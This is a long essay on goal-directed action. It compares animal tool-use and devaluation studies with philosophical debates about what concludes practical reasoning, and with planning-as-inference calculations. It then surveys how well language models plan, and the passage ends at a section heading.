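In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) set up each stage of the problem so that a crow could not see the other stages from it. In one version, a crow had to use a stick to pull a stone from a tube, ignore a second stick, and drop the stone onto a platform that released meat. In another, it had to use a stone to get a stick. The researchers then mixed in trials with a shortcut, in which the crow's starting stone would release the meat directly and the other tools were useless. A crow that fetched a second tool out of habit would still fetch one in these trials. Four of eight crows mastered all three versions, two of them within 26 trials. A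 crow named Saturn, which had made no mistakes in 20 trials of the first version, failed once the shortcut was included.

The shortcut is the best evidence in these studies that some crows keep the final goal in mind, but it came after a great deal of practice. The birds made about 30 errors on average just learning to choose between tools in separate compartments. When Gruber and colleagues later varied the apparatus instead of the tools, three crows quickly solved one version, but only one crow solved the other within 60 trials.

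### Bonobos, a wolf and a cow

Field observations from 2025 and 2026 have added to the list of animals that use objects as means, but they rarely include such controls. In *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use*, Zanutto, Funkhouser and colleagues (2026) left a log with food in its holes in the forest enclosures of a Congolese sanctuary. Of 48 bonobos, 34 used tools on it, and 28 arrived at least once already carrying a tool or suitable material, which the researchers regard as planning. But the first bonobo in each group to arrive with suitable material did not use it, and bonobos are known to drag branches about anyway. Still, arrivals with tools became more frequent as the experiment went on, as one would expect if the bonobos were bringing them for the log.

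Artelle and Paquet (2025), in *Potential Tool Use by Wolves (Canis lupus)*, describe a wolf that carried a crab trap's buoy out of the sea, pulled in the line until the trap surfaced, and ate the bait. The trap was under water when the wolf started, so it was not pulling at food it could see. But nobody knows how many traps it had pulled at before. A pet cow named Veronika, which Scientific American covered in 2026, scratches herself with a broom, using its two ends for different purposes. Among other animals, researchers had consistently documented this only in chimpanzees.

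Researchers have become more careful to check whether animals in laboratory tests are just following simple rules. In an earlier experiment, apes chose between two tools whose middles were hidden in boxes. They picked the intact tool over one whose ends did not line up, but controls suggested that they may only have been avoiding a certain arrangement of ends. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken* revisited the question using food instead of tools and reported a more positive result.

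### The same tests for machines

Programs that learn from rewards can take the rat's tests almost unchanged. The simplest kind stores one number for each action, based on the rewards that followed it. Suppose that it has learned that pressing a lever is worth 1, and the food then becomes poisonous, with a value of −1. In a test without rewards, nothing changes the number stored for the lever, so the program goes on pressing. A program that instead stores what each action leads to can recalculate:

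value of pressing = P(food | pressing) × value of food = 1 × (−1) = −1

An agent that calculates the outcome of each action before choosing stops working for a reward as soon as the reward is devalued. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* combines this slow calculation with a faster method, looking up a stored value for each action, in one simulated agent. The agent uses the stored value unless the calculation is worth the extra time. Like Adams's rats, it responds to devaluation after moderate training but not after long training.

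Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, got a similar result without building in a habit system. Their agent has two neural networks of the same size that receive the same information. Training rewards the agent for success, but penalises it for complexity in one network and for disagreement between the two. The simpler network comes to store whatever the agent does most often, and the more flexible one overrides it when necessary. After contingency degradation, the agent was slower to give up the action if it had trained for longer, and this effect shrank when the researchers disabled the simpler network. When they disabled the more flexible network in a navigation task with two possible destinations, the agent went to the more common destination regardless of its instructions.

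Such agents show that a machine can pass or fail these tests for the reasons psychologists proposed. They are weaker evidence about rats, because researchers chose their designs partly to reproduce what rats do.

The Animal-AI environment, which opened with a competition in 2019, is a simulated arena where programs look for food among walls, ramps and movable objects. Its designers adapted the tests from animal psychology and kept them hidden from the competitors, so nobody could train a program on them. In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 30 of the entries with 52 children aged six to ten. The programs were about as good as the children at simple navigation but much worse at making detours and remembering objects that had gone out of sight. Both groups did badly on the tool-use tasks, so a low score on them is weak evidence of what a program lacks. When Matteo Mecattini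 and colleagues connected language models to the arena in 2024, the models completed some tasks without special training, but children did better.

Other researchers have posed tool problems in words. In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik asked children, adults and language models whether they would use a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is the object most associated with a compass, but only the teapot has a round base to trace. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and the language models of the time did so less often. In tests on MacGyver, a collection of over 1,600 household problems from the same year, models often proposed physically impossible steps. The models tested are now several generations old, and the robot experiments of July 2026 suggest that newer ones are considerably more capable with real objects.

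### Tests that a machine may have read about

A language model's training text very probably included descriptions of the trap-tube test, along with the solution, the inverted control and the objections to the test. If the model answers a written version correctly, it may be recalling a journal article. Betty's history raised the same problem on a smaller scale, because nobody knew what she had learned in the wild, though Rutz and colleagues could look for clues by observing wild crows. Developers could search a model's training text for descriptions of the test, but the model might also have learned the answer from a differently worded problem.

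Changing the facts makes for a better test than changing the wording. An experimenter could describe a tube in which released food floats upwards, so that the upside-down trap is the dangerous one. A model would then lose the food if it repeated the published answer instead of working out the effect of its push. As with the rooks' tubes, the experimenter should make the remembered answer fail, and also include versions where no tool is necessary. A failure would still need careful interpretation, because the model might have misread the description, much as the apes may have had trouble handling the tool.

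Devaluation tests transfer less well to artificial agents. An experimenter can change a language-model agent's goal in one sentence, but the agent reads that sentence as a new instruction, whereas a rat receives no instruction to stop pressing the lever. Machines are easier to test in other ways. A rat keeps learning during the test, but a programmer can switch off an agent's learning, run it a thousand times from the same starting point, and disable one part of it to see what changes.

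## What concludes practical reasoning

Tests such as outcome devaluation can show that an action depends on a belief and a desire, but they don't show where reasoning ends and action begins. The three main answers from philosophers are that practical reasoning ends in a judgment about what one ought to do, in an intention to do it, or in doing it. Brunero points out in *The Conclusion of Practical Reasoning* that these answers concern the proper end of reasoning, which is not always the point at which a person stops thinking. For example, someone who dies while weighing up two jobs has stopped reasoning without concluding anything.

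Four cases separate the answers. A woman who wants to read in a dark room decides to flip the light switch, but her arm is suddenly paralysed. A man who usually shops on Fridays decides today to shop next Thursday, because the shops will be closed on Friday. The reader of the mystery novel judges that they should get back to their conference paper, and reads on. A cook spends an hour making dinner, thinking about the work throughout. In its simplest version, each view says that the reasoning ends at these points:

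| Case | Judgment view | Intention view | Action view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed woman | When she judges that she should flip the switch | When she intends to flip it | Never |
| Shopper | Today | Today | Next Thursday |
| Novel reader | With the judgment | Not yet | Not yet |
| Cook | With each judgment about what to do next | With each new intention | When dinner is ready |

### Judgments

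Joseph Raz and Robert Audi hold that practical reasoning concludes in a judgment about what one ought, or has reason, to do. On this view, all reasoning works with contents that can be true or false, and practical reasoning differs from other reasoning only in its subject matter. Working out how one should have travelled to work yesterday is very similar to working out how to travel tomorrow, even though nobody can act on a conclusion about yesterday.

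Raz also argues that reasoning succeeds when the reasoner realises something, for instance that certain facts support a conclusion. Once the novel reader realises that there is conclusive reason to work on the paper, they have nothing left to discover, but they lack the resolve to do it. Raz observes that it would be odd to ask such a person when they will finish their reasoning.

Brunero replies with a case in which someone reasons to an intention without making any such judgment. A woman thinks she ought to stay in tonight, but she intends to go to a party. She believes she can get there only by driving up 27th Street, so she forms the intention to drive that way, still thinking that she ought not to. If a phone call had interrupted her just before she formed that intention, her reasoning would have been incomplete.

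Raz could say that the woman in the party case also had nothing left to discover by then. Brunero answers that this would rule out ordinary theoretical reasoning as well. Carroll's Tortoise accepted the premises and accepted that they supported the conclusion, but he still had to draw it. This answer is not quite decisive, because a person who sees that true premises prove something usually believes it already, whereas people often see what they should do without intending to do it. But the party case is a problem for Raz even without the Tortoise, because the woman never judges that she ought to take 27th Street, and a neighbour with no interest in the party could also judge that it is the only way there.

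Others argue that a judgment is not practical enough to conclude practical reasoning. Alvarez (2010), in *Reasons for Action and Practical Reasoning*, objects that someone can judge that they ought to do something without ever deciding to do it. Brunero replies that a judgment can guide choices just as an intention does. A shopper who judges that she ought to buy either garlic or ginger can pick up the ginger without first forming an intention to buy one or the other.

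### Intentions

Broome describes reasoning in *Practical Reasoning and Inference* as a mental process in which some attitudes give rise to another according to a rule. The rule applies to the type of each attitude as well as its content. Intending to attend a conference and believing that one will attend have the same content but lead to different conclusions. Someone who intends to attend, and believes that this requires registering in advance, can correctly come to intend to register only if she also believes that registering is up to her. If she has left it to her secretary, she cannot correctly reach that intention.

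Reasoning can go no further than an intention, because a physical action also takes a working body. Broome wrote in 2002, in a line Brunero quotes, that "Intending to act is as close to acting as reasoning alone can get us." The paralysed woman seems to support this, since nothing is missing from her reasoning, whereas something would be missing if a sudden mental block kept her from forming the intention. Jonathan Dancy, who defends the action view, objects that she might be equally blameless in both cases. Brunero agrees about the blame but thinks that only the mental block would leave her reasoning incomplete.

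The shopper is an even better example for Broome. In his version, the man decides in July to shop on a certain Thursday in late August. By early August he has forgotten, and if anyone asked, he would say he was shopping on the Friday as usual. He still has the intention, and he will remember it when the week comes. On the action view, he would spend early August in the middle of reasoning he had forgotten.

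The case of the novel reader is harder for the intention view to explain. Broome thinks people can reason from believing they ought to do something to intending to do it, which he calls "enkratic reasoning" in his *Précis* (2015). If so, the reader stopped one step before forming an intention. Brunero instead concedes to Raz that this step is not reasoning, but says intentions can still conclude other kinds of reasoning, such as the party-goer's.

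Dancy draws a different lesson from such cases. A father may recognise that he ought to believe his son committed a crime, but be unable to. If the novel reader's case shows that forming an intention is not part of reasoning, the father's case should show the same of forming a belief, and the judgment view would fail too. Brunero replies, as he did to Raz, that passing from "I ought to believe this" to believing it may not be reasoning, but that there are other ways of reasoning to a belief. His concession therefore seems the better course. The reader asked what they ought to do and found out, while the party-goer already had a plan and was working out how to carry it out.

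### Actions

The action view starts from the idea that practical reasoning has to settle what to do. Dancy (2021), in *Response to Schwenkler*, gives the example of a teacher who marks an essay, decides for various reasons that it merits a B+, and gives it that grade. The teacher could also have gone from those reasons to giving the grade without first thinking that the essay merits it. Reasons for acting are primarily reasons to act, so on this view an action is a natural response to them.

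Tenenbaum (2007), in *The Conclusion of Practical Reason*, argues that the intention view is unstable, because an intention always leaves something to settle. Suppose the woman's arm is fine and she intends to turn on the light. If children are asleep in the room, and she would rather let them sleep than read, her reasoning supports the intention only other things being equal. Now suppose there are no children, but her computer is between her and the switch. She could carry out her intention by shoving the computer aside and damaging it, but nothing in her reasoning justified damaging a computer in order to read. To act well, she still has to work out how to turn on the light.

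A more detailed intention, to walk round the computer, doesn't solve the problem. She might still flip the switch with her mouth, or come across broken glass that she couldn't see from her chair. An intention to turn on the light in some way that does no greater harm would cover every possibility, but she would still have to find one. She might instead form a new intention at each step. Tenenbaum replies that such an intention is an aspect of the action itself. The intention view would then lose its main advantage, that reasoning could be complete even if no action followed.

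Skilled action is a further difficulty. An expert tennis player who decides on a hard shot to the open side of the court forms no intention about the angle of the racket. But she still controls the shot and would send it elsewhere if a child ran onto the court. Similarly, it would be artificial to divide the cook's hour in the kitchen into a series of intentions. *In the Beginning Was the Doing* (2013) argues that if reasoning can conclude in an action, one of its premises must also be an action, so that a person can reason from browsing abstracts to reading an article. On this view, the cook could reason from frying onions to adding the tomatoes.

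Tenenbaum's argument depends on the claim that if the woman damages her computer while nothing is wrong with her beliefs and ends, her reasoning is at fault. In *The conclusion of practical reasoning*, Brunero borrows Paul's (2013) reply that people can be irrational in how they carry out an intention without having reasoned badly. This seems right if the woman shoves the computer aside without thinking. If she stops to consider the computer and chooses badly, she has reasoned badly, but about a new question, and that reasoning can end in its own intention. Bratman's traveller likewise decided when to fly before deciding how to reach the airport.

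Tenenbaum's standard is also very demanding. If reasoning ends only when nothing is left to settle, nobody finishes deciding to do anything until they have done it. Tenenbaum accepts this. In his example, Larry decides at 11.45 to ring a restaurant at noon, dies at 11.55, and so never reaches an unconditional conclusion. But when someone reaches for the light switch and clumsily sets off an alarm, Tenenbaum says the conclusion is the action of trying to turn on the light. He means an outward attempt, though, and the paralysed woman makes none, so he has to say that she too reached no conclusion.

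Dancy treats reasoning that ends in action as the central case, but still counts the paralysed woman's thinking as reasoning because it is similar enough. Brunero replies that this does not answer Audi's objection, since Audi thinks even the central cases combine reasoning with the action based on it. Luthra offers a way to accept part of each position. He holds that practical reason has the function of guiding action but that acting is not part of reasoning, so practical reason "reaches past itself" and depends on physical abilities to succeed.

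Philip Clark avoids the paralysis case by making the weaker claim that the action is the conclusion in the sense that it is what the agent intends. The paralysed woman does intend to flip the switch. Tenenbaum objects that this makes the conclusion something the agent represents, whereas the man in Aristotle's example actually walks. Brunero adds that it spoils the usual contrast between theoretical and practical reasoning, because it compares a belief, which is an attitude, with the content of an intention. Clark's version is therefore compatible with the intention view.

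### The gap between idea and act

Tenenbaum and Paul both start from the fact that thought is general and each action is particular, but Tenenbaum infers that reasoning must continue into the action, while Paul infers that it must stop before it. In an interview with Marshall, in *How far do you have to go before it's a crime*, Paul gives the example of signing a contract. The reasons for signing it do not favour one of six pens over the others, or signing with a middle initial over signing without, so the signer has to just pick one. Paul thinks this is nearly always so: the reasoning supports a type of action but not a particular way of doing it.

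Paul also describes three agents who each conclude that they should bomb an enemy target. One doesn't foresee that civilians will die, another foresees it as an unwelcome side effect, and the third counts it as part of the goal. Because all three perform the same type of action, Paul infers that they must differ in attitude.

Schwenkler, in *How Can There Be Reasoning to Action?*, rejects the assumption that people can reason to an option only if reasons favour it over the others. A parent has chicken, sausage and tofu in the fridge, with some reason to cook each, and cooks the chicken. The parent can say that it is for dinner and that it is healthy, so this differs from acting for no reason. But a detective with equally good evidence against three suspects may not simply conclude that the butler did it. Dancy adds that reasons never favour a particular act of believing either, yet people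 still reason to beliefs. On his view, a hungry ass between two identical bales of hay can reason its way to eating hay, but not to eating from the left-hand bale.

The pen example therefore supports less than Paul needs. The bomber example is a better argument, though a defender of the action view could say that the two bombers do different things intentionally, and that the difference lies in the intentions within their actions. Reasoning also has to close the gap in some cases but not in others. Nobody needs to think about which pen to use, but someone facing Ford's bomb has to work out which wire to cut, because picking one arbitrarily could be fatal.

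### Actions or decisions

Alvarez proposes that practical reasoning concludes in a decision if the time to act is later, and in an action if the time to act is now. In the second case, the agent need not make a separate decision, because deciding consists in acting, and the reasoning is incomplete until the agent acts.

This deals well with the shopper, but for the paralysed woman it only restates the action view. It also makes the verdict depend oddly on timing. Suppose she decides at seven to flip the switch at eight, and is paralysed at eight. On this view, she completed her reasoning at seven, but if she had gone through the same considerations at eight and been unable to move, she would not have completed it. Alvarez argues that decisions and actions are not so separable, since a person who claims to have decided, then does nothing when the moment comes, gives us reason to doubt the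 claim. But she makes an exception for external obstacles, and if sudden paralysis counts as one, the woman's failure to move is no reason to doubt that she had decided.

Tenenbaum rejects such a hybrid for the opposite reason. He thinks that if reasoning can end in an action, there may be little reasoning left that ends in an intention, since most actions take time and skill. Brunero's own pluralism allows judgments and intentions as conclusions but excludes actions. It easily accounts for the paralysed woman, the shopper and the novel reader, and it allows the cook to reach several conclusions in an hour. It leaves open whether her skilled adjustments between those conclusions are also reasoning. That question is partly verbal, since people can use "reasoning" more or less broadly. But it also concerns whether someone who thinks well and acts clumsily has made a mistake in reasoning, which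 allowing more than one kind of conclusion does not settle.

### Ranked plans, goals and tool calls

The parcel robot's software can contain a rough counterpart of each answer. A list that ranks fetching the key above calling the caretaker is like a judgment. The item "unlock Room 12" in the robot's store of adopted goals is like an intention. If a language model controls the robot, the model's tool call to open the drawer is the nearest thing to an action.

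If the network loses that call, the drawer stays shut and the paralysis case arises again. An engineer reading the log would probably say the model had finished choosing, and would repair the network. A defender of the action view could say the model only made an attempt, and that the action would have been opening the drawer. The comparison illustrates the three views but is not evidence for any of them, because engineers chose where to divide the model from the network and could have chosen differently.

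## Choosing an action and predicting one

"I am going to fail this exam" can express either a prediction or a decision. A student who hasn't studied may be predicting failure, while a student who thinks failing would impress somebody may have decided to fail. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, take the sentence from Anscombe and argue that both students believe they will fail and differ only in how they reached that belief, one from evidence and the other from what seemed worthwhile. If that is right, practical reasoning ends in a belief about what one will do, and choosing an action is a special way of predicting it.

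### Intention as a kind of belief

Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya all hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, a view called cognitivism about intention. Ordinary speech gives this view some support. People express intentions by saying "I am going to do it", which sounds like a statement of fact, and Paul Grice observed in 1971 that it is peculiar to say "I intend to do it, but I might not."

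Such a belief is not enough for an intention, since a person can believe that they will snore tonight without intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention reviews several proposals for what else is needed. One is that the belief must rest on a desire to do the thing, but then the desire alone produces the action and the belief only records the result. In Velleman's 1989 account, an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment. People want to know what they are doing, so once they expect to take a walk, they have a motive to take it. Bratman objected that every expectation would create such a motive. Someone who expects to trip over a step, or to mispronounce a word, would be just as strongly motivated to do so. Setiya, like Harman in his later work, requires that the belief itself guide and motivate the action through practical thought. This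 rules out the tripping case, but it assumes much of what the theory was meant to explain.

A woman who is still deciding whether to walk to work does not yet have good evidence that she will. Grice complained that if deciding were forming a belief, it would be "a case of licensed wishful thinking". The usual reply is that forming the belief gives her evidence for it. If she knows she generally does what she decides to do, then once she has decided to walk, she has good grounds for thinking she will.

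This reply has an odd consequence, which Holton explains in *Free Will XV*, his lecture notes on Velleman. When beliefs fulfil themselves, a person may be able to affirm either of two incompatible propositions and be right. The woman would be right whether she concluded "I will walk" or "I will cycle", so the evidence cannot settle which she should conclude. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, argues that in such cases one ought to believe whatever would be best if true. Critics reply that this makes deciding too much like faith. A man at the edge of a chasm might know that he could leap it if he believed he could, but have no other evidence that he can. Setiya answers that people may form such beliefs without prior evidence when they know how to perform the action, as the woman does but the man may not.

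### Deriving coherence from belief

The main attraction of cognitivism is that it might explain why it is irrational to intend an end without intending the necessary means. Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, sets out the derivation for a traveller who intends to go to New York this afternoon but does not intend to buy a ticket. If intending involves believing, the traveller has the first of these beliefs, and he also has the second:

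1. I will travel to New York this afternoon.
2. I will travel to New York this afternoon only if I intend to buy a ticket.
3. Therefore, I intend to buy a ticket.

A rational person who believes the first two lines must either accept the third or give up one of the others. If the traveller gives up the first, he no longer intends to go. If he gives up the second, he no longer thinks he has to intend to buy a ticket. Either change makes him coherent, and the only norm involved is about belief.

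But the traveller may accept the third line when it is false. Suppose he thinks he settled on buying a ticket last week, when in fact he put off the decision and forgot. His beliefs are coherent, but he does not intend the means. This is Bratman's objection, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* puts in terms of people who misconstrue their own intentions. Setiya has tried to answer it by arguing that a false belief of this kind is itself a failure of theoretical rationality. Even if it is, correcting the belief would not be enough, because the traveller would still have to decide whether to buy a ticket or stay at home.

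Brunero adds a problem about people who are unsure they will succeed. A man intends to lift a heavy log that has fallen onto his porch, but he has no opinion about whether he will manage it, so he seems to have an intention without the belief. Harman would say that the man intends only to try. But suppose he thinks that he will lift the log only if he bends his knees, and he does not intend to bend them. He is plainly incoherent. Yet he can try without bending his knees, as he did last time, when he failed. If he intends only to try, he is therefore not incoherent according to the theory. Velleman suggests that "intend" is ambiguous, and that the man has lifting the log as a goal but not as a plan. This does not help either, because people can be incoherent about their goals too.

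Brunero also doubts that norms of belief would explain the practical norm, even if every agent who broke the practical norm also broke a norm of belief. The traveller can escape incoherence by cancelling his trip because he no longer feels like going, but nobody may drop a weather forecast because they dislike the weather it predicts. *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* defends a stronger thesis, that every motivating state is a belief and every practical norm is a norm for belief. A defender of this thesis would have to find a norm for belief that the forgetful traveller breaks, and then explain why obeying it requires him to make a decision.

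### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe illustrated the difference between intending and predicting with a shopping list. A man goes round a shop with a list of things to buy, and a detective follows him, writing down whatever he takes. Suppose both lists include butter, but the basket contains margarine. The detective's record is wrong and he should correct it, but the shopper's mistake is in what he did, so crossing out "butter" would not fix it. Anscombe described the shopper's mistake as "not one of judgment but of performance". Many philosophers treat this example as the source of the idea that beliefs and intentions have opposite directions of fit.

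Marušić and Schwenkler can accept most of this. They borrow Velleman's distinction between accepting something so as to reflect the truth, as the detective does, and accepting it so as to create the truth, as the shopper does. They count both as believing. Bad news should also affect the two kinds of belief differently. Suppose a smoker who intends to give up and an observer both learn that most people who give up start again within a month. The observer should become less confident that the smoker will succeed, while the smoker may respond by throwing away the ashtrays and avoiding certain friends. Marušić and Schwenkler allow that the smoker might instead conclude that giving up is not worth the effort, but that is also a practical conclusion. Their view therefore treats the contrast between the lists as a contrast between two kinds of belief. It reduces intention to belief, but does not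 reduce practical reasoning to theoretical reasoning.

Other philosophers think that direction of fit understates the difference. In *Intellectual Isolation*, Fix argues that the metaphor suggests a single relationship between thought and object that can point either way. On Fix's account, practical thought produces its object, a relationship that theoretical thought lacks. When Fix cooks with his partner in order to spend time with him, the cooking depends on that thought, whereas a tree does not depend on what anyone thinks about it. A sleepwalker who made similar movements would not be acting. Anscombe had likewise described practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands". Sebastian Rödl goes further and, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports, calls an action "a movement that is thought".

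Fix argues that choosing differs from predicting because a practical thought represents its object as depending on that very thought. The difference cannot just be that a choice produces its object, because a man's fear that he will trip can make him trip. The frightened man does not think of his fall as depending on his fear, or at least not as something to bring about.

Fix's main target is intellectualism, his name for another view that makes practical reason theoretical, though without treating decisions as predictions. Its defenders, such as Raz and Derek Parfit, say that people use practical reason to find out what there is reason to do, and then decide with a separate capacity, the will. Parfit accordingly distinguished "What ought I to do?" from "What shall I do?" Bratman's driver seems to illustrate the separation, since the driver takes one of the highways although no judgment favours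 either. Fix objects that if a judgment about reasons is no more connected with action than a judgment about trees, nobody can act *from* it, and considerations that nobody can act from are not reasons for action. An intellectualist could reply that drivers act on what they learn from maps, though a map has no tendency to move a car. The main disagreement is whether reasons require a closer connection than this between judging and acting, as Fix's objection assumes.

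### The same inference with a different point

Alvarez builds on Anscombe's later view that practical and theoretical reasoning use the same truths for different purposes. On this account, the goal determines which facts a person considers and when she can stop. For example, a doctor recommends relaxing activities to a patient to lower her blood pressure. Skiing and sailing both relax her, but sailing costs more and companions for it are harder to find. She goes skiing and does not need to look further, because skiing is satisfactory.

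Velleman's self-fulfilling beliefs seem to weaken the contrast between the parent, who may cook any of three dinners, and the detective, who may not simply pick a suspect. The woman on her way to work could predict "I will walk" or "I will cycle", and whichever she believed would come true. This is only a minor problem for Alvarez's view. If the woman walks because it is more relaxing, she cites that as an advantage of walking, not as a sign that she is going to walk.

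Predictions about oneself still have a place in practical reasoning, though White shows how they can distort it. Niko Kolodny and Brunero explain why the woman who has decided on Lisbon should not book the flight to Oslo by treating her intention as a prediction of where she will go. Her reason to book depends on how good a week in Oslo would be and how likely booking is to help her spend one there.

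White's objection is clearest when going to Oslo would be much better but the traveler intends to go to Lisbon. She can then predict that she would not take the flight to Oslo even if she booked it. Her reason for booking it disappears, while her reason for booking the flight to Lisbon remains, so her intention to make the worse choice makes that choice look right. White proposes that she has a reason to book *for the sake of* going to Oslo, not simply a reason to book. That reason comes from the value of the trip, so predicting that she won't go does not weaken it.

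### Planning as inference

Some planning programs do work by prediction, and they can go wrong in a similar way. In 2003 Hagai Attias proposed treating an agent's actions as unknown quantities and calculating how probable each one is on the assumption that the agent has reached its goal. Matthew Botvinick and Marc Toussaint discussed the approach in 2012 as an account of how brains might plan, and a 2018 tutorial by Sergey Levine connected it with programs that learn from rewards. The program pretends that it has already observed success and infers the action that led to it, much as a doctor infers a disease from a symptom. The formula is Bayes' rule:

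P(action | success) = P(success | action) × P(action) ÷ P(success)

P(success) is the sum of P(success | action) × P(action) over all the available actions.

Suppose the parcel robot can reach Room 12 by a north or a south corridor. It has taken the north corridor on 90 per cent of its trips, although deliveries succeed only 20 per cent of the time by that route and 80 per cent of the time by the south corridor.

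| Corridor | P(action) | P(success given action) | Product | P(action given success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 ÷ 0.26 = 69% |
| South | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.08 ÷ 0.26 = 31% |

This is a correct prediction. If the building manager hears that yesterday's parcel arrived and has to bet on the route, north is the better bet. But it is bad advice on which route to take, because a delivery by the south corridor is four times as likely to succeed. The formula favours north only because P(action) reflects the robot's habits. If the robot starts with no preference between the corridors, the formula gives south a probability of 80 per cent.

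Another remedy is to repeat the calculation, using each result as the next value of P(action). Every round multiplies the odds in favour of south by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or four. The odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, 16:9, 64:9 and 256:9, so the probability of south rises from 10 per cent to 31, 64, 88 and 97. The probability approaches certainty unless it started at zero, so a robot that had never used the south corridor would never discover it this way.

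The later figures no longer predict what the robot did on a successful trip. The 97 per cent, for instance, is the probability that it went south given the hypothetical that it used the same corridor four times and succeeded every time. The repetition uses the formula for prediction to find the action with the highest chance of success.

### Assuming good luck

Treating success as observed also changes what the program infers about the world. Suppose the robot can get through the north corridor only if a fire door is open, which it is 20 per cent of the time, and the door does not affect the south corridor. Given success, the probability that the door was open is 0.196 ÷ 0.26, or about 75 per cent. This inference is sound for a delivery that succeeded, but a robot planning a delivery has no evidence of success. If it relied on the 75 per cent figure, it would overestimate the chance that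 the door will be open.

When outcomes vary in how good they are, a program that assumes success and infers which action led to it can reverse the ranking of the options. Levine's tutorial converts rewards into probabilities by the rule P(success | outcome) = e^reward, where no reward is above zero. Suppose the reward is minus one for each minute that a parcel is late. A safe route that always makes the parcel two minutes late has a success probability of e⁻², or about 0.14. A risky route that is on time half the time and ten minutes late otherwise has a success probability of just over 0.50. With no initial preference between the routes, the program assigns the risky one a probability of 79 per cent, even though its parcels are five minutes late on average. Similarly, someone who reasons back from having become rich may conclude that they should buy a lottery ticket.

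Levine's remedy is to hold the probabilities of events fixed, so that assuming success changes only the program's inference about what the robot would have done. The program then compares the routes' average rewards, minus two and minus five, and assigns the safe route a probability of about 95 per cent.

### What prediction leaves out

These repairs show how much someone has to add to a predictor before it chooses well. Most obviously, someone has to define success. The formula works equally well for failure. Given that a delivery failed, the probability that the robot went north is 0.72 ÷ 0.74, or 97 per cent, and a saboteur could use this to choose a route. Someone must also keep the robot's habits from determining its choice of route, because a model trained only to predict the robot's trips would send it north nine times in ten.

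The success rates must also reflect the effect of taking each corridor. If the robot has used the south corridor only at night, when the building is empty, the 80 per cent success rate may be due to the time of day. The robot also needs a rule for turning the final probabilities into a movement, either by taking the most probable corridor or by drawing one at random.

A cognitivist could describe all this as further theoretical reasoning. It is a factual question which corridor gives the best chance of success, and the answer is south. If an engineer then connects the motors so that the robot does whatever it concludes it will do, "I will take the south corridor" is a true prediction. But "I will take the north corridor" would also have been true if the robot had concluded that instead, so accuracy is no reason to choose one over the other. North is the worse choice because the delivery would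 probably fail, and this matters only because delivering the parcel is the goal.

Choosing therefore requires a standard, which prediction does not have, for accepting a conclusion. In that respect the two differ in kind, and more evidence or more accurate calculation would not remove the difference. But the inference is the same for the robot and for the manager betting on its route, as Alvarez's view implies. The standard can be a rule about what to do with a calculation, and need not belong to a separate capacity of the sort Fix describes.

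If the robot decides to go south but finds itself in the north corridor, it should turn round, whereas a program that only tracks the robot should correct its record. In this respect, the robot resembles Anscombe's shopper and the tracking program resembles the detective. A system can follow the robot's rule without reasoning about anything. A thermostat does so when it changes a room's temperature to match its setting.

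## Language models as planners, 2022 to 2026

Language models learn from text that contains many plans, so a model asked how to get a parcel into a locked room might work out a plan or adapt one from its training text. From 2022, researchers tested models on the formal problems that classical planners solve. Early models did so badly that several researchers concluded that language models cannot plan. The best models now solve about as many of these problems as the best classical planners, but they still do poorly on some tasks that sound easier, such as arranging a three-day trip.

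### Three ways to make a model plan

The simplest way to plan with a language model is to describe the problem and ask for a whole plan. The model writes every step before the agent acts, and a program can check that each step's preconditions hold and that the last step reaches the goal. The plan fails if it relies on an object being in a drawer and the drawer turns out to be empty.

The second way is to alternate reasoning with tool calls. Shunyu Yao and colleagues named this method ReAct, and *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) describes it as a strong baseline for later methods. A model steering the parcel robot would write that it needs the key, send the robot to the drawer, read that the drawer is empty, and then reason about whom to ask. The model can respond to surprises, but it may take a step it cannot undo before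 thinking far enough ahead.

In the third way, the model only translates the request into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, and a classical planner does the search. LLM+P (2023) was an early example. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a repair stage, in which further calls to the model fix syntax errors and missing constraints before the planner runs again. The translation still has to be right. If it omits that Room 12 is locked, the planner will return a plan that is valid for the PDDL description but treats the room as unlocked.

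### The claim that models cannot plan

In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, and a year later they released PlanBench, a set of small test problems. Its block-stacking problems involve at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, according to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). The models of the time could not reliably solve even problems this small.

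They did far worse on obfuscated tasks, in which unrelated words or random strings replace the meaningful names. The operator for unlocking a room might then look like this:

```
(:action xk7q
  :parameters (?a ?b)
  :precondition (and (v3mt ?a) (p9rz ?b) (w2hd ?b ?a))
  :effect (and (j6bn ?a) (not (c8ls ?a))))
```

A classical planner handles a planning problem the same way when its readable names are replaced, but early language models failed almost completely on the renamed version. Kambhampati and others argued that the new names leave the problem and its solutions unchanged, so a system that reasons from preconditions and effects should do equally well with either set of names. They concluded that the models' successes on ordinary problems must have come from the names. On this view, a model produces "hold" after "pick up" because the words go together in text, and it retrieves something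 like a plan without working one out.

Asking models to write out their reasoning or criticise their own plans did not reliably improve their planning. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues argued that models could not plan by themselves and should propose plans for a separate program to verify.

### 360 new problems

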